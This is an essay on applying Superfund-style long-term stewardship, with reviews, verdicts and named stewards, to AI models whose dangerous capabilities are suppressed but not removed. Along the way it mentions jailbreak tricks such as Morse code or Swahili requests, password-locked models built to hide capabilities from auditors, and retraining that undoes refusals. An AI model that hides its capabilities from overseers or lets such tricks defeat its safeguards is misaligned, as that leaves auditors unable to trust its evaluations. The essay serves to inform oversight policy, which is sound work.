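# Long-term stewardship for AI models whose harmful capabilities are suppressed but not removed

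## Hazards left in place, in the ground and in AI models

In environmental policy, long-term stewardship is the care of a hazard that remains after a clean-up, for as long as it stays dangerous. At many polluted sites in the United States, clean-up crews leave some of the waste in the ground under a cover. Somebody then has to keep people off the site, watch for leaks and repair the cover, in some cases indefinitely. AI developers appear to face a similar problem. Their language models learn a wide range of abilities, a few of which could help a person do serious harm. Developers usually train the models not to use these, but the training often leaves the abilities in place.

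### How a model learns something and then learns not to show it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and engineers don't set them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on which more than 100 experts advised, describes how training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, which has to predict what comes next. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next one slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

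A model gains abilities as a by-product of learning to predict text. It predicts Spanish text better once its weights encode Spanish vocabulary and grammar, so a model trained on much of the internet can write Spanish whether or not anyone intended it to. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues point out that a model whose training text includes virology papers may be better able to help with dangerous work in biology.

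Suppose the developer wants a model that never uses Spanish. The standard method is a second stage of training, called post-training. Staff write sample conversations in which the model politely refuses, in English, to answer a question in Spanish, and they train it on those. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer they rated well. Testers also look for tricks that still get the model to use Spanish, and the developer trains the model against each one they find. Tricks that have worked on real safeguards include putting the request in Morse code or in Swahili. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most of the known tricks, but people keep finding more.

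After this training, the model declines every Spanish request the testers can think of, but it may still be able to use Spanish. Each step scored only the model's answers, so a model that had lost its Spanish would get the same ratings as one that had only learned to decline. Learning to decline probably changes the weights less than losing Spanish would, and the model needs a little Spanish to recognise which requests to decline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, discusses earlier work arguing that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Later training on an unrelated task may then accidentally restore those abilities.

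A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not normally show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) defines one kind more precisely. A model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is *hidden* from any developer or auditor who does not know that prompt. The paper's experiments used models deliberately trained to imitate a strong performer when the prompt contained a password and a weak performer when it did not. For example, a model trained this way might show that it knows Spanish only when given the password. The definition leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but that a little further training would, which is a large omission for some models.

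### Suppression and removal

Suppression is training or filtering that stops a model from showing a capability it still has. Removal is leaving a capability out of a model, or taking it out, so that the model would have to learn it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws nearly the same distinction, but it discusses removing training data rather than removing a capability.

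They start from the premise that a developer can't delete knowledge of Spanish from a model like an entry from a database, because it isn't stored in one place in the weights. The sure way to remove a piece of data is to take it out of the training text and train a new model from scratch, which specialists call the "gold standard" and which is often prohibitively expensive. Even then, the new model may be able to produce what was removed, because models generalise. It can produce a particular phone number even if the developer deleted every document containing it, because its training text contains many other phone numbers. Likewise, if a developer deleted every text labelled as Spanish, the new model could still learn some Spanish from quotations in English books and from its knowledge of Italian and Portuguese.

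Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. But Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning of generative models as suppression, because it makes unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing that the model could never produce it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model so that its Spanish could later be removed. The model had 64 million weights and learned from simple stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of its 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. When the training text was Spanish, only this reserved part could change. For a quarter of the English text, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero,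 which removed most of the model's Spanish but also made its English somewhat worse.

They compared this with the simpler method of leaving the Spanish stories out. That also worked when the labels were right, but filtering lost much of its effect once even a few unlabeled Spanish stories slipped through. The reserved-part method weakened more slowly. The team then repeated the exercise with biology, which is closer to what people worry about, using a model of 254 million weights and English Wikipedia. Both models are tiny by commercial standards. A developer also has to choose this kind of removal before training starts, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

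### Who holds the weights

Some suppression happens outside the weights. The provider of the no-Spanish model could screen incoming questions, block any Spanish in the model's answers, check who opens an account and monitor what customers do. These safeguards leave the model unchanged. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter that has to learn what Spiderman looks like in order to block pictures of him. Similarly, a provider that had removed every trace of Spanish from its model would probably still keep some in the filter.

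Safeguards of this sort depend on the provider's control of the computers that run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and customers reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model within limits, but making the weights downloadable gives up far more control over a latent capability. Anyone with the weights can remove the filters, run the model unobserved and train it on Spanish text until the refusals stop, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

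The omission in the password researchers' definition matters here. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can get Spanish from it if some prompt brings it out. A person with the weights can get Spanish as long as it is easy to retrain. The same model can therefore be fairly safe while only its provider has the weights and unsafe once someone else does. That can happen without anyone deciding to release the model, because thieves can steal weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

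### What one can do with contaminated ground

The owner of contaminated ground can remove the contamination, seal it in, or restrict who comes near. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains each to the people who live nearby. Removal often means excavation: in EPA's *A Citizen's Guide to Soil Excavation* (2001) this is digging up polluted soil to clean it or to dispose of it in a landfill. Sealing in usually means a cap, a cover that keeps rain from washing the contaminants into the groundwater and wind from blowing them off the site. "Caps do not destroy or remove contaminants," according to EPA's *Community Guide to Capping*. A cap is an engineered control, a physical barrier. Restrictions on people go by the name of institutional controls, and they are legal or administrative: a zoning rule against houses, say, or a notice in the deed. EPA's *Superfund* guidance expects them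 to supplement engineered controls and rarely to be the only remedy at a site. (Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.)

The Spanish example fits this scheme fairly well. Leaving the Spanish stories out of training, or zeroing the part of the network that holds them, corresponds to excavation. Refusal training corresponds to the cap. Account checks, terms of use and the decision to keep the weights on the provider's own machines correspond to the zoning rule. Filters are harder to place because they are barriers that someone has to operate every day. The fit is loose in other ways too. Excavated soil still has to be managed at a landfill, whereas zeroing weights leaves nothing to move elsewhere. A more serious difference is that a cap lies on top of the waste, so an inspector can drill through it and take a sample, while refusal training changes the same network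 that holds the Spanish, with no clean boundary between the two.

The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) gives the fullest explanation of why hazards are left in the ground. The department had 144 waste sites and estimated that 109 of them were unlikely ever to be clean enough for unrestricted use. Available technology could not remove some of the contamination. Elsewhere, clean-up would have cost too much, endangered workers or done more environmental damage than it was worth. Other things being equal, the committee preferred reducing contamination to isolating it, but these obstacles often ruled that out. It compared site management to a three-legged stool that rests on contaminant reduction, isolation and stewardship. Stewardship in the National Research Council's sense includes the institutional controls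 as well as monitoring, record-keeping, enforcement, periodic checks on whether the arrangement still works, and a continuing search for better ways to remove the remaining contamination.

AI developers leave hazards in place for similar reasons. Retraining a leading model from scratch is enormously expensive, and removing dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology texts it was meant to find. Fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data. Some developers accept such losses and filter anyway. But as long as removal is this expensive and imprecise, developers will release many models that still contain dangerous knowledge.

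### Asbestos and forever chemicals

As early as 2019, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference. He said that it turns out to be everywhere, although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that people may regret its latent effects "after it's already too hard to get it all out". The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019) reproduces his remarks. He made the comparison again in a Harvard Gazette article, which the Center also excerpted. There he was discussing badly done AI in health care, and his examples were image software that mistook a picture of a cat for guacamole and facial-recognition programs with gender and skin-type biases.

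Miranda Bogen, also a first author of the unlearning paper, took the idea further in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds that spread into raincoats, food packaging, water supplies and human blood before the public learned of their dangers, in part because the manufacturer DuPont suppressed its own evidence. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in a similar way, at low doses and with causes that are hard to link to any one victim. She therefore suggests that toxic injury law and the Superfund programme "may be instructive". She notes that the comparison is limited because AI models keep multiplying and a minor tweak can change how safe one is, whereas the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable. She adds that restricting a system that produces information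 raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

Bogen and Zittrain are both writing about AI harms in general, and neither comparison concerns suppressed capabilities. Bogen observes that when AI policy people talk about chemical and radiological risk, they mostly mean help with weapons, and she wants more attention for harms like biased hiring tools. The pollutants in both comparisons have already dispersed, whereas a suppressed capability is more like waste under a cap, in a known place, where the party that put the cap there can be identified. Bogen's Superfund suggestion may therefore suit suppressed capabilities better than the general harms she raised it for, at least while the model stays on its provider's machines.

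The main harmful capabilities are help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. It is still hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials would stop such a person. There is also evidence that criminal groups and attackers with links to states have misused AI for cyberattacks. Filtering training data seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge, such as biology, than on narrower behaviours, and the skill of breaking into software overlaps heavily with the ordinary programming ability that developers sell. Removing much of the biological knowledge is therefore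 at least conceivable, while suppression will probably remain the main safeguard against hacking.

When contamination is sealed in place, environmental law requires monitoring, use restrictions and reviews every five years, and imposes liability for later leaks. Could a similar regime work for overseeing AI models whose harmful capabilities are suppressed but not removed?

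## How the law manages contamination that stays

### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, did much to shape the American rules for buried waste. In the 1890s William Love began digging a canal there to generate hydroelectric power, but the project failed. The Hooker chemical company later used the trench as a dump. University at Buffalo Libraries' *Background Information* puts the total at about 22,000 tons of mixed chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. Hooker then covered the trench with soil and sold the land to the city's school board for one dollar.

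According to CHEJ's *Love Canal*, a campaign group's history of the site, the deed to the school board contained a warning about the buried chemicals and a clause releasing Hooker from future liability. A document defending the company, held in the ToxicDocs archive, says Hooker also wrote to the board and appeared before it to warn that the ground was unsuitable for construction. In 1954, builders working on an elementary school found chemicals seeping under the foundation. University at Buffalo Libraries' *Love Canal Glossary* records that the board agreed to move the site and continued building. The school opened in 1955, and hundreds of families moved into new houses nearby.

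Heavy rain and snow in 1975 and 1976 raised the groundwater at Love Canal. Drums surfaced, and an oily residue seeped into basements. In August 1978 the state closed the school and President Carter declared the first of two emergencies. About 950 families eventually left. In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund. Insurance Journal (2004) attributes its passage largely to Love Canal.

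Hooker's defenders blame the later building work rather than the dumping. If they are right, the case for stewardship is even stronger, because looking after the site would have mattered more than digging a better trench. The first buyer received the warning, but nobody was responsible for checking what happened on the land afterwards, and a family buying a house there years later may never have seen the warning.

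### From the decision to the cap

Suppose a landfill outside a small town took drums of industrial solvent until 1975. The drums have rusted, and solvent is dissolving into groundwater that moves slowly towards some houses. Digging everything up would be expensive and dangerous for the workers. Under the Superfund law, treatment that permanently reduces a hazard is preferred but not always required. In this case, EPA decides to leave the waste where it is.

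EPA explains its choice in a public document called a Record of Decision. The record states what the remedy has to achieve, such as keeping solvent out of drinking water, and the highest concentration of each chemical that may remain. It also lists the parts of the remedy: a cap, a drain to catch contaminated water, monitoring wells, a fence, and restrictions on digging and drilling. The detail matters because reviewers will compare the site with this document for decades, after the people who wrote it have left.

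Contractors then build the cap and the drain. For Love Canal, EPA's *Five-Year Review Report* (2024) describes a clay cap at least three feet thick, which the state later covered with a larger plastic liner, about 18 inches of clean soil, and vegetation. The cap now extends over 40 acres. A drain around the waste collects leachate, the contaminated water that comes out of a landfill, and a plant on the site treats it before it enters the city sewers. In 2022 the plant treated about 3.9 million gallons, including a little from a neighbouring landfill. Sealing waste in therefore means running a small water-treatment plant indefinitely. Occidental, the company that Hooker became part of, has been responsible for that work since 1995, under the state's supervision.

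Monitoring shows whether the barrier holds. Love Canal has 153 active monitoring wells, and the operator tests only some of them for chemicals each year. The operator also measures water levels. Groundwater just outside the drain stands at least a foot higher than the water in it, so water flows towards the drain and carries contamination with it. If the levels evened out, the operator would have a warning before any chemical reached a distant well.

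### Restrictions on people

A cap fails if somebody digs through it to lay a foundation. Institutional controls are meant to prevent this, and EPA's *Recommended Evaluation of Institutional Controls* (2011) sorts them into four kinds. At the imaginary landfill they might look like this:

| Kind of control | Example at the landfill | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A covenant against digging through the cap | The present owner and, if the lawyers do it properly, every later one |
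| Governmental | A town ordinance against new wells | Everyone in the area, until the town changes it |
| Enforcement | A court-approved settlement that obliges the polluter to maintain the cap | Usually only the parties to it |
| Informational | A notice in the deed that there is waste below | Nobody |

The Love Canal warning would count as an informational notice. Such a notice can deter a careful buyer, but no court will enforce it.

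A covenant can keep a restriction on land in force after the land is sold. Under an ordinary contract, the landfill owner's promise to the state not to dig would bind only that owner, and the next owner could dig. In a covenant, the owner grants another party, often the state environmental agency, a right in the land, in this case the right to forbid digging. The two sides record the covenant in the public land records, where a buyer's lawyer will find it during the usual title search. The covenant "runs with the land", which means that the agency can enforce the restriction against the buyer just as it could against the seller.

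Whether a covenant binds later owners depends on state property law. ITRC, a coalition of environmental regulators led by US states, reports that nearly half the states have passed statutes based on a model law, the Uniform Environmental Covenants Act, partly to remove old obstacles to binding later owners. A covenant can still lose to an older claim. If the owner had already mortgaged the landfill and then defaulted, the bank's foreclosure might wipe out the covenant, because the bank's claim came first. The remedy is to get the bank to agree beforehand that the covenant takes priority.

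Covenants can also impose a duty to act. The National Research Council points out that when the federal government transfers contaminated land to a buyer who had no part in polluting it, the deed must include a covenant that the United States will carry out any further clean-up found necessary.

Regulators usually combine several kinds of control because each has weaknesses. At Love Canal, the city has given the state a permanent easement (a right to use someone else's land) over the capped area, and the state lets Occidental occupy it to run the treatment plant. Zoning and deed restrictions limit three of the surrounding areas to commercial or industrial use. These restrictions bind later owners until the state decides they are no longer necessary. Anyone who wants to build houses there must first replace at least six inches of surface soil. Twelve occupied homes still remain in two of the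 areas, and the state is considering whether to file notices so that future buyers and tenants learn of the restrictions.

EPA's *Five-Year Review Recommended Template* (2016) includes a table that lists, for each restriction, the contaminated soil or water, the parcel, the activity the restriction prevents, and the title and date of the legal document behind it. A reviewer can see at once if a restriction that the remedy relies on was never put in a legal document.

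### When the law requires a review

Section 121(c) of the Superfund law, added in 1986, applies when a remedy leaves hazardous substances at a site. It assigns duties to the President, which an executive order delegates to EPA and other federal agencies. The agencies must review the remedy at least every five years to make sure it protects people and the environment. If a review shows that more action is appropriate, they must take it or require someone else to. They must also report to Congress which sites need reviews, what the reviews found and what actions followed.

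The statute refers to "any" hazardous substances remaining, which taken literally would cover almost every site. The regulation that EPA reproduces beside it is narrower. It requires a review only if contamination remains "above levels that allow for unlimited use and unrestricted exposure", meaning that the land would not be safe for every use. If EPA cleans the soil well enough for a warehouse but has to forbid houses, the site still needs review, however little contamination is left, because its safety depends on a restriction. This test is useful and would carry over fairly naturally to AI. A model would need stewardship if it were safe only as long as some safeguard held.

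For a remedy under the 1986 rules, the countdown to the first review normally starts when construction begins, and signing each review report starts the countdown to the next. If the remedy consists only of legal restrictions, the first countdown starts when EPA signs the decision. Reviews can stop only when the land becomes safe for any use, which may never happen at a capped landfill. EPA still reviews Love Canal, which came off the national list of priority sites in 2004. It does so as a matter of policy, because the remedy there predates the 1986 amendments and the statute doesn't require reviews. In New Jersey, New York and Puerto Rico alone, EPA completed reviews of 32 sites in a year, many of them landfills (EPA, 2025).

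Finding leaks is the operator's ongoing job. At Love Canal, the operator tests the treated water every quarter, inspects the drain twice a year, samples wells annually and sends the state a yearly report. The five-year review is instead meant to check whether the whole arrangement still makes sense, including whether the operator is looking for the right things.

### The three questions

EPA's *Five-Year Reviews, Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) and Answers* advises staff to start the review nine to twelve months before the deadline. A typical team might include a groundwater specialist, an expert in health risks and a lawyer. They read the monitoring data, inspect the site, notify the community and sometimes interview neighbours and local officials. The company that caused the pollution may supply data and studies, but EPA has to check their quality and reach its own conclusion.

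EPA's *Comprehensive Five-Year Review Guidance* (2001), which is still in use, gives the team three questions to answer.

**Is the remedy working as the decision documents intended?** At the landfill, the team would check that the fence is intact, that solvent levels in the wells are not rising, that nobody has drilled for water and that no shrubs are growing on a cap designed for grass. They would also note repeated pump replacements or spending far above plan, since either may mean the design is wrong even though nothing has leaked yet.

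**Are the assumptions behind the remedy still valid?** A remedy may be working as designed while knowledge of the hazard has changed. EPA normally freezes the legal standards for a site on the day it signs the decision, so a new regulation does not automatically force anyone to rebuild the cap. EPA justifies this partly on the grounds that reviewers must consider whether the old standard is still safe enough. For substances that cause cancer, EPA generally accepts an added risk of between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If new research showed that the permitted level of solvent carried a risk of one in a thousand, the reviewers could recommend a stricter level and, if necessary, a different remedy. For example, EPA cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre in 2001, and it generally expects reviewers to apply the new limit where people drink the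 groundwater or might do so.

In a more recent example, a state programme tested eight wells at Love Canal in 2019 for forever chemicals and another newly regulated pollutant, which the original remedy had not addressed. One well, already the most polluted on the site, had 65 nanograms per litre of the forever chemical PFOA. The following year the state set a limit of 10. EPA concluded that the remedy still protected people, because the drain captures the water around that well and nobody drinks it. The operator will keep testing for these chemicals.

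For AI models, this second question may be the most useful part of the procedure. Someone can publish a new way around a model's refusals even if the refusals haven't changed since release. A reviewer who only reran the original tests would miss it.

**Has anything else come to light?** The last question covers anything the others miss. EPA's guidance gives the example of a site mapped as entirely above the 500-year flood level that is partly flooded in a 100-year flood. The flood map was wrong, so every plan based on it has to be reviewed.

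### The five verdicts

If the answers are yes, yes and no, EPA will normally find the remedy protective. Otherwise the team has to judge how serious the problem is. There are five possible verdicts, and the landfill could receive any of them over its life:

- **Will be protective.** Contractors are still building the cap, and the team expects it to work once they finish.
- **Protective.** The cap, the drain and the restrictions all work, and the team sees no reason why they should stop.
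- **Short-term protective.** Nobody is drinking the contaminated water now, but the owner never recorded the covenant against drilling. The site is safe for the moment and needs further action to stay safe.
- **Not protective.** A family is drinking from a contaminated well, or solvent is spreading unchecked and poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Deferred.** The team doesn't yet know whether solvent vapour is getting into basements. EPA has to give a date by which it will decide, and it then publishes the answer as an addendum. The next full review still falls due five years after the original report, so a deferral doesn't buy extra time.

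A remedy can be judged "not protective" even if no one has been harmed. The guidance gives the example of a groundwater treatment system that cannot meet a new, stricter standard, at a site where the old standard now looks unsafe. The remedy is "not protective" even though drilling restrictions keep people from drinking the water. However, a remedy that needs repairs may still count as protective.

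The short-term verdict seems particularly well suited to AI. Unlike a simple pass or fail, it would let a developer report both that no known method currently extracts a dangerous capability from its model and that this is unlikely to last without further work.

For each problem, the report has to recommend an action, name who will carry it out and which agency will supervise, and set a date. It also states whether the problem affects people's safety now or only in future. EPA's regional offices report progress to headquarters every year, but the record of follow-up is mixed. Love Canal's 2024 review found no problems and gave the verdict "protective".

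### A permanent public steward

At Love Canal, a large company is still around to run the pumps. The factories that made American nuclear weapons left waste that will outlast any company, and in 2003 the federal government founded a permanent organisation to look after it, the Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management. Two of its directors, Glascock and Melendez, say it is responsible for 101 sites in more than 30 states and territories, and they expect it to have nearly 125 by 2030.

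The office takes over a site when clean-up ends and the department has no further use for it. Near Durango, Colorado, for instance, it looks after 2.5 million cubic yards of radioactive debris from a uranium mill that closed in 1963. The waste lies in a disposal cell, a covered mound of 42 acres. A long-term surveillance plan requires staff to inspect the surface every year, test the groundwater and make repairs. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules also require at least one inspection a year at former commercial uranium mills. The office also surveys the land around disposal cells from the air, so that it can deal with a growing gully before it reaches the waste.

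Much of the work has little to do with engineering. The office preserves the records of each clean-up, meets local residents and tribal governments, and pays for the pensions and medical insurance of former contractors' workers. A National Academies committee that studied the department's sites similarly expected a steward to handle monitoring, enforcement and record-keeping, manage the land, repair what breaks, remind the neighbours what is buried there and make sure there is money for all of it. Its main recommendation was that the department consider these tasks when choosing a remedy, because a cheap clean-up can leave a site that is very hard to look after.

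AI has no equivalent of this office. When a developer withdraws a model or goes out of business, no public body has the job of taking over the weights, the safety records and the list of known weaknesses.

### Asbestos in schools

Many American schools contain asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders once used widely for insulation and fireproofing. Inhaling its fibres can cause cancer, and a school, unlike a landfill, can't be fenced off to keep people away. Asbestos material in good condition releases few fibres if nobody disturbs it, and careless removal can put more fibres into the air than leaving it in place.

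Congress addressed asbestos in schools in the Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act of 1986. Under EPA's 1987 rules, a school district must have an accredited inspector look for asbestos in its buildings and write a management plan for each school. The district may remove the asbestos, seal it, enclose it, repair it or, if it is in good enough condition, leave it in place and monitor it. The district must appoint a trained person to oversee the plan. Caretakers must also be trained, since they are the people most likely to drill into a ceiling that contains asbestos. Each year the district must tell parents and staff that they can read the plan.

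The rules require two regular checks of the asbestos that remains. At least every six months, someone has to look it over for visible changes, which is simple enough for school staff to do. At least every three years, an accredited inspector has to examine it again and assess its condition.

Asbestos in schools is in some ways a better comparison for AI than the landfill. People use a language model every day, as children use a classroom, and its value depends on that use. The asbestos rules allow daily use and focus on activities that could release the hazard, such as drilling and renovation. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably retraining, even for a harmless purpose.

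### What the regimes take for granted

All of these arrangements depend on knowing where the contamination is. A covenant attaches to a particular parcel, a monitoring well works because groundwater flows from one point to another, and a school's management plan records which ceilings contain asbestos. Solvent can spread, but it does so from a particular place and at a speed a specialist can estimate. A hosted model meets this condition reasonably well, but an open-weight model no longer does once people have downloaded it.

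Stewards also need something they can measure. In 2021, the laboratory found benzene at 6,800 micrograms per litre in the most polluted well at Love Canal. Reviewers can compare such a figure with a legal limit and with the well's earlier readings, which is how they know that the well's total contamination from solvents and similar compounds has been stable since the early 1990s. No comparable unit exists for how much help a model could still give with a biological weapon if its refusals failed.

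An identifiable party also has to be responsible for the contamination. Occidental runs the pumps at Love Canal, a school district is responsible for the asbestos in its ceilings, and the Department of Energy is responsible for its old factories. If the polluter has disappeared or has no money, EPA or the state generally takes over the work. The lead federal agency remains responsible for reviews even if the land is sold.

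Finally, an authority with the power to enter the site, demand data and order repairs has to exist for as long as the hazard does. The agency that New York created in 1980 to resettle the Love Canal neighbourhood dissolved in 2003 after finishing its work, but EPA and the state's environmental department continued the reviews. In 1953 the school board knew where the waste was and who had put it there, but EPA, which might have stopped the board from building on it, did not exist until 1970.

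## The case for stewardship of AI models

Developers can't yet reliably remove a dangerous capability from a finished model, and people already use models with such capabilities every day. Somebody therefore has to manage the remaining hazard. Advocates of stewardship argue that the provider should do it, under public supervision, for as long as the model stays dangerous.

There is no standard statement of the case for stewardship. Miranda Bogen raised Superfund as a possible guide to AI harms in general. In 2024 Merlin Stein and two co-authors argued that governments should collect information on how people use AI after its release and link it to incident records, as regulators in some other industries do. They were writing about monitoring, not about hazards left in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems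 from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep its scope manageable. None of these authors proposes a full stewardship regime, so the case has to combine their work with what stewards already do at contaminated sites.

### Why the duty should last as long as the hazard

An approval based on tests at release becomes less informative every month, because attackers keep improving while the model stays the same.

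A provider also tends to lose interest in a model while the model is still hazardous. It may earn most of its money from the model in the first year or two and then release a better one. Its safety staff move to the new model, but the old weights still contain the suppressed capabilities. Without a lasting duty, the provider would stop looking after the old model when that suited its business, whether or not the model was still dangerous.

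The provider is usually the party best able to steward a model, because it holds the weights, sees how customers use the model and can change the filters within hours. It also profits from releasing the model with the harmful capability still in it.

Finally, a lasting duty of stewardship gives providers more reason to remove harmful capabilities instead of suppressing them. A provider that must pay for years of testing whenever it leaves virology in a model may find it cheaper to filter the virology out of the training data. The National Academies committee wanted the Department of Energy to weigh later care in the same way.

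All of this applies mainly to hosted models, where the provider can still do something useful after release.

### What a steward would have to do

For a model that is safe only while some safeguard holds, stewardship would involve six duties.

The provider would keep a public record of the harmful capabilities that remain in a model. At release, it would test the model twice, once with the safeguards on and once with as many as possible off. The difference between the results is a rough measure of how much harmful capability the safeguards suppress. Publishing the full results would be riskier than publishing a map of a landfill. Few people have a reason to dig up buried solvent, but a detailed account of the information a model contains about viruses could help an attacker choose which model to attack. So the provider would probably publish a summary and give the full results to the regulator.

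**A named steward**, one senior person at the company, would be accountable for the model and have the authority to restrict it. The record would also name who takes over if the company fails.

Access restrictions include identity checks for customers who want help with sensitive biology, and limits on retraining. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent for model weights of a land covenant, which binds every later owner. If a bankrupt company sold its models, the buyer might have no obligations to anyone unless a contract or a new law imposed them.

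Stewardship would include scheduled retesting with current methods. Testers would repeat the original tests to see whether the safeguards still work as designed, then try the best attacks published since to see whether the original assumptions still hold. They would also look for unplanned changes, such as customers connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

An outside body would choose among verdicts like those of a five-year review. The provider could supply data, as polluters do, but could not choose the verdict. Most models with a suppressed capability would probably receive "short-term protective", because it is very hard to show that no attack will ever work. If nearly every model received the same verdict, people would learn little from it, and the useful part of the review would be its list of problems, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

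If new evidence undermined the original approval, the regulator could reopen the decision and order more safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. Whether the provider should also pay for harm is a separate question of liability.

### A file for an imaginary model

Suppose a company releases a hosted model called Heron in January 2027. Specialists have written 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and kept them private. The numbers and the regulator in this example are invented.

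- **January 2027.** With its safeguards off, Heron answers 60 of the questions correctly. With them on, it answers 2. The record gives both figures and lists the safeguards behind the difference: refusal training, a filter on answers, identity checks and a ban on retraining by customers. It names the company's head of risk as steward. It also lists events that would reopen the file, such as theft of the weights or a public method that extracts more than 10 correct answers. The verdict is "short-term protective".
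- **July 2027.** Testers repeat the January tests and again get 2 correct answers. They then try the methods published since, and one of them gets 35. Heron's refusals work exactly as they did in January, but the assumption that nobody could get around them has failed. The verdict is "not protective". The company restricts biology questions to verified laboratories the same day and improves its filter. In August the best attack gets 4 answers, and the verdict goes back to "short-term protective".
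- **2028.** The company wants to let customers retrain Heron on their own documents, which is rather like asking to dig through the cap. The regulator defers its verdict for three months while testers retrain a copy on harmless customer-service conversations. The copy's refusals weaken, and it answers 20 questions. The company agrees to test every retrained copy before a customer can use it.
- **2029.** Heron 2 comes out and most customers move to it. Reviewers find that nobody has updated the old model's filter for eight months, because the people who used to do it now work on Heron 2. No known attack gets through yet. The verdict is "short-term protective", and the steward has 30 days to fix the filter.
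- **2030.** The company withdraws Heron. Customers can no longer send it prompts, so reviewers stop testing its refusals and ask where the weights are. There are five copies, one of them on the machines of a drug company that had a special contract. The company keeps one copy for research and deletes the rest, including the drug company's, while an auditor watches.
- **2033.** The company goes bankrupt. The public office named in the original record deletes the last copy and closes the file, but keeps the records in case an undiscovered copy turns up.

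Unlike a capped landfill, a hosted model can be deleted, so "as long as the hazard lasts" may be a fairly short time. For Heron, it was six years. But if thieves had copied Heron's weights in 2029, deleting the company's copies would not have ended the hazard.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several existing laws already require parts of this.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they do, and how often | When the duty ends |
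|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor performance continuously, from December 2027 at the earliest | At the end of the system's "lifetime", which the article leaves undefined |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, at no set interval | No end date |
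| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Update a safety report when something undermines it, and every six months for the most capable models | Regular updates end once a model is no longer among the provider's most capable; weight security ends when the provider deletes or publishes the weights |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Fix security flaws as they appear, from December 2027 | After a support period, usually of at least five years |
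| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most capable models | Review a safety framework yearly, report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days | No end date for a particular model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Appears to depend on the developer's size, not on the model's hazard |

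Article 72 sounds most like stewardship. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on high-risk systems "throughout their lifetime". However, the law classifies systems as high-risk by their use. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. Having suppressed virology capabilities doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk. A recruitment tool built on the same model would be high-risk, but its provider would be checking how well it handles job applications rather than whether the virology capabilities stay suppressed.

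These rules are not yet in force either. Lawmakers postponed them this year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on what a monitoring plan should contain.

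Some weak evidence suggests that companies don't do much of this monitoring voluntarily. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. In 77 per cent of them, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes, and outsiders such as journalists and users had discovered 95 per cent of the incidents. But they relied largely on keywords in the reports, and a problem that a company found and fixed quietly would probably never have reached their database. They also excluded malicious misuse, which is the main worry with a suppressed capability.

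Article 55 is more relevant to a model like Heron. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning that their unusual capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission presumes this risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold it is now reviewing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to attack their own models in tests and reduce the risks they find. It sets no schedule for repeating the tests. It also sets no end date for these duties, so the Commission could argue that they continue after a model is withdrawn, and a provider could argue that they end because the model is no longer on the market.

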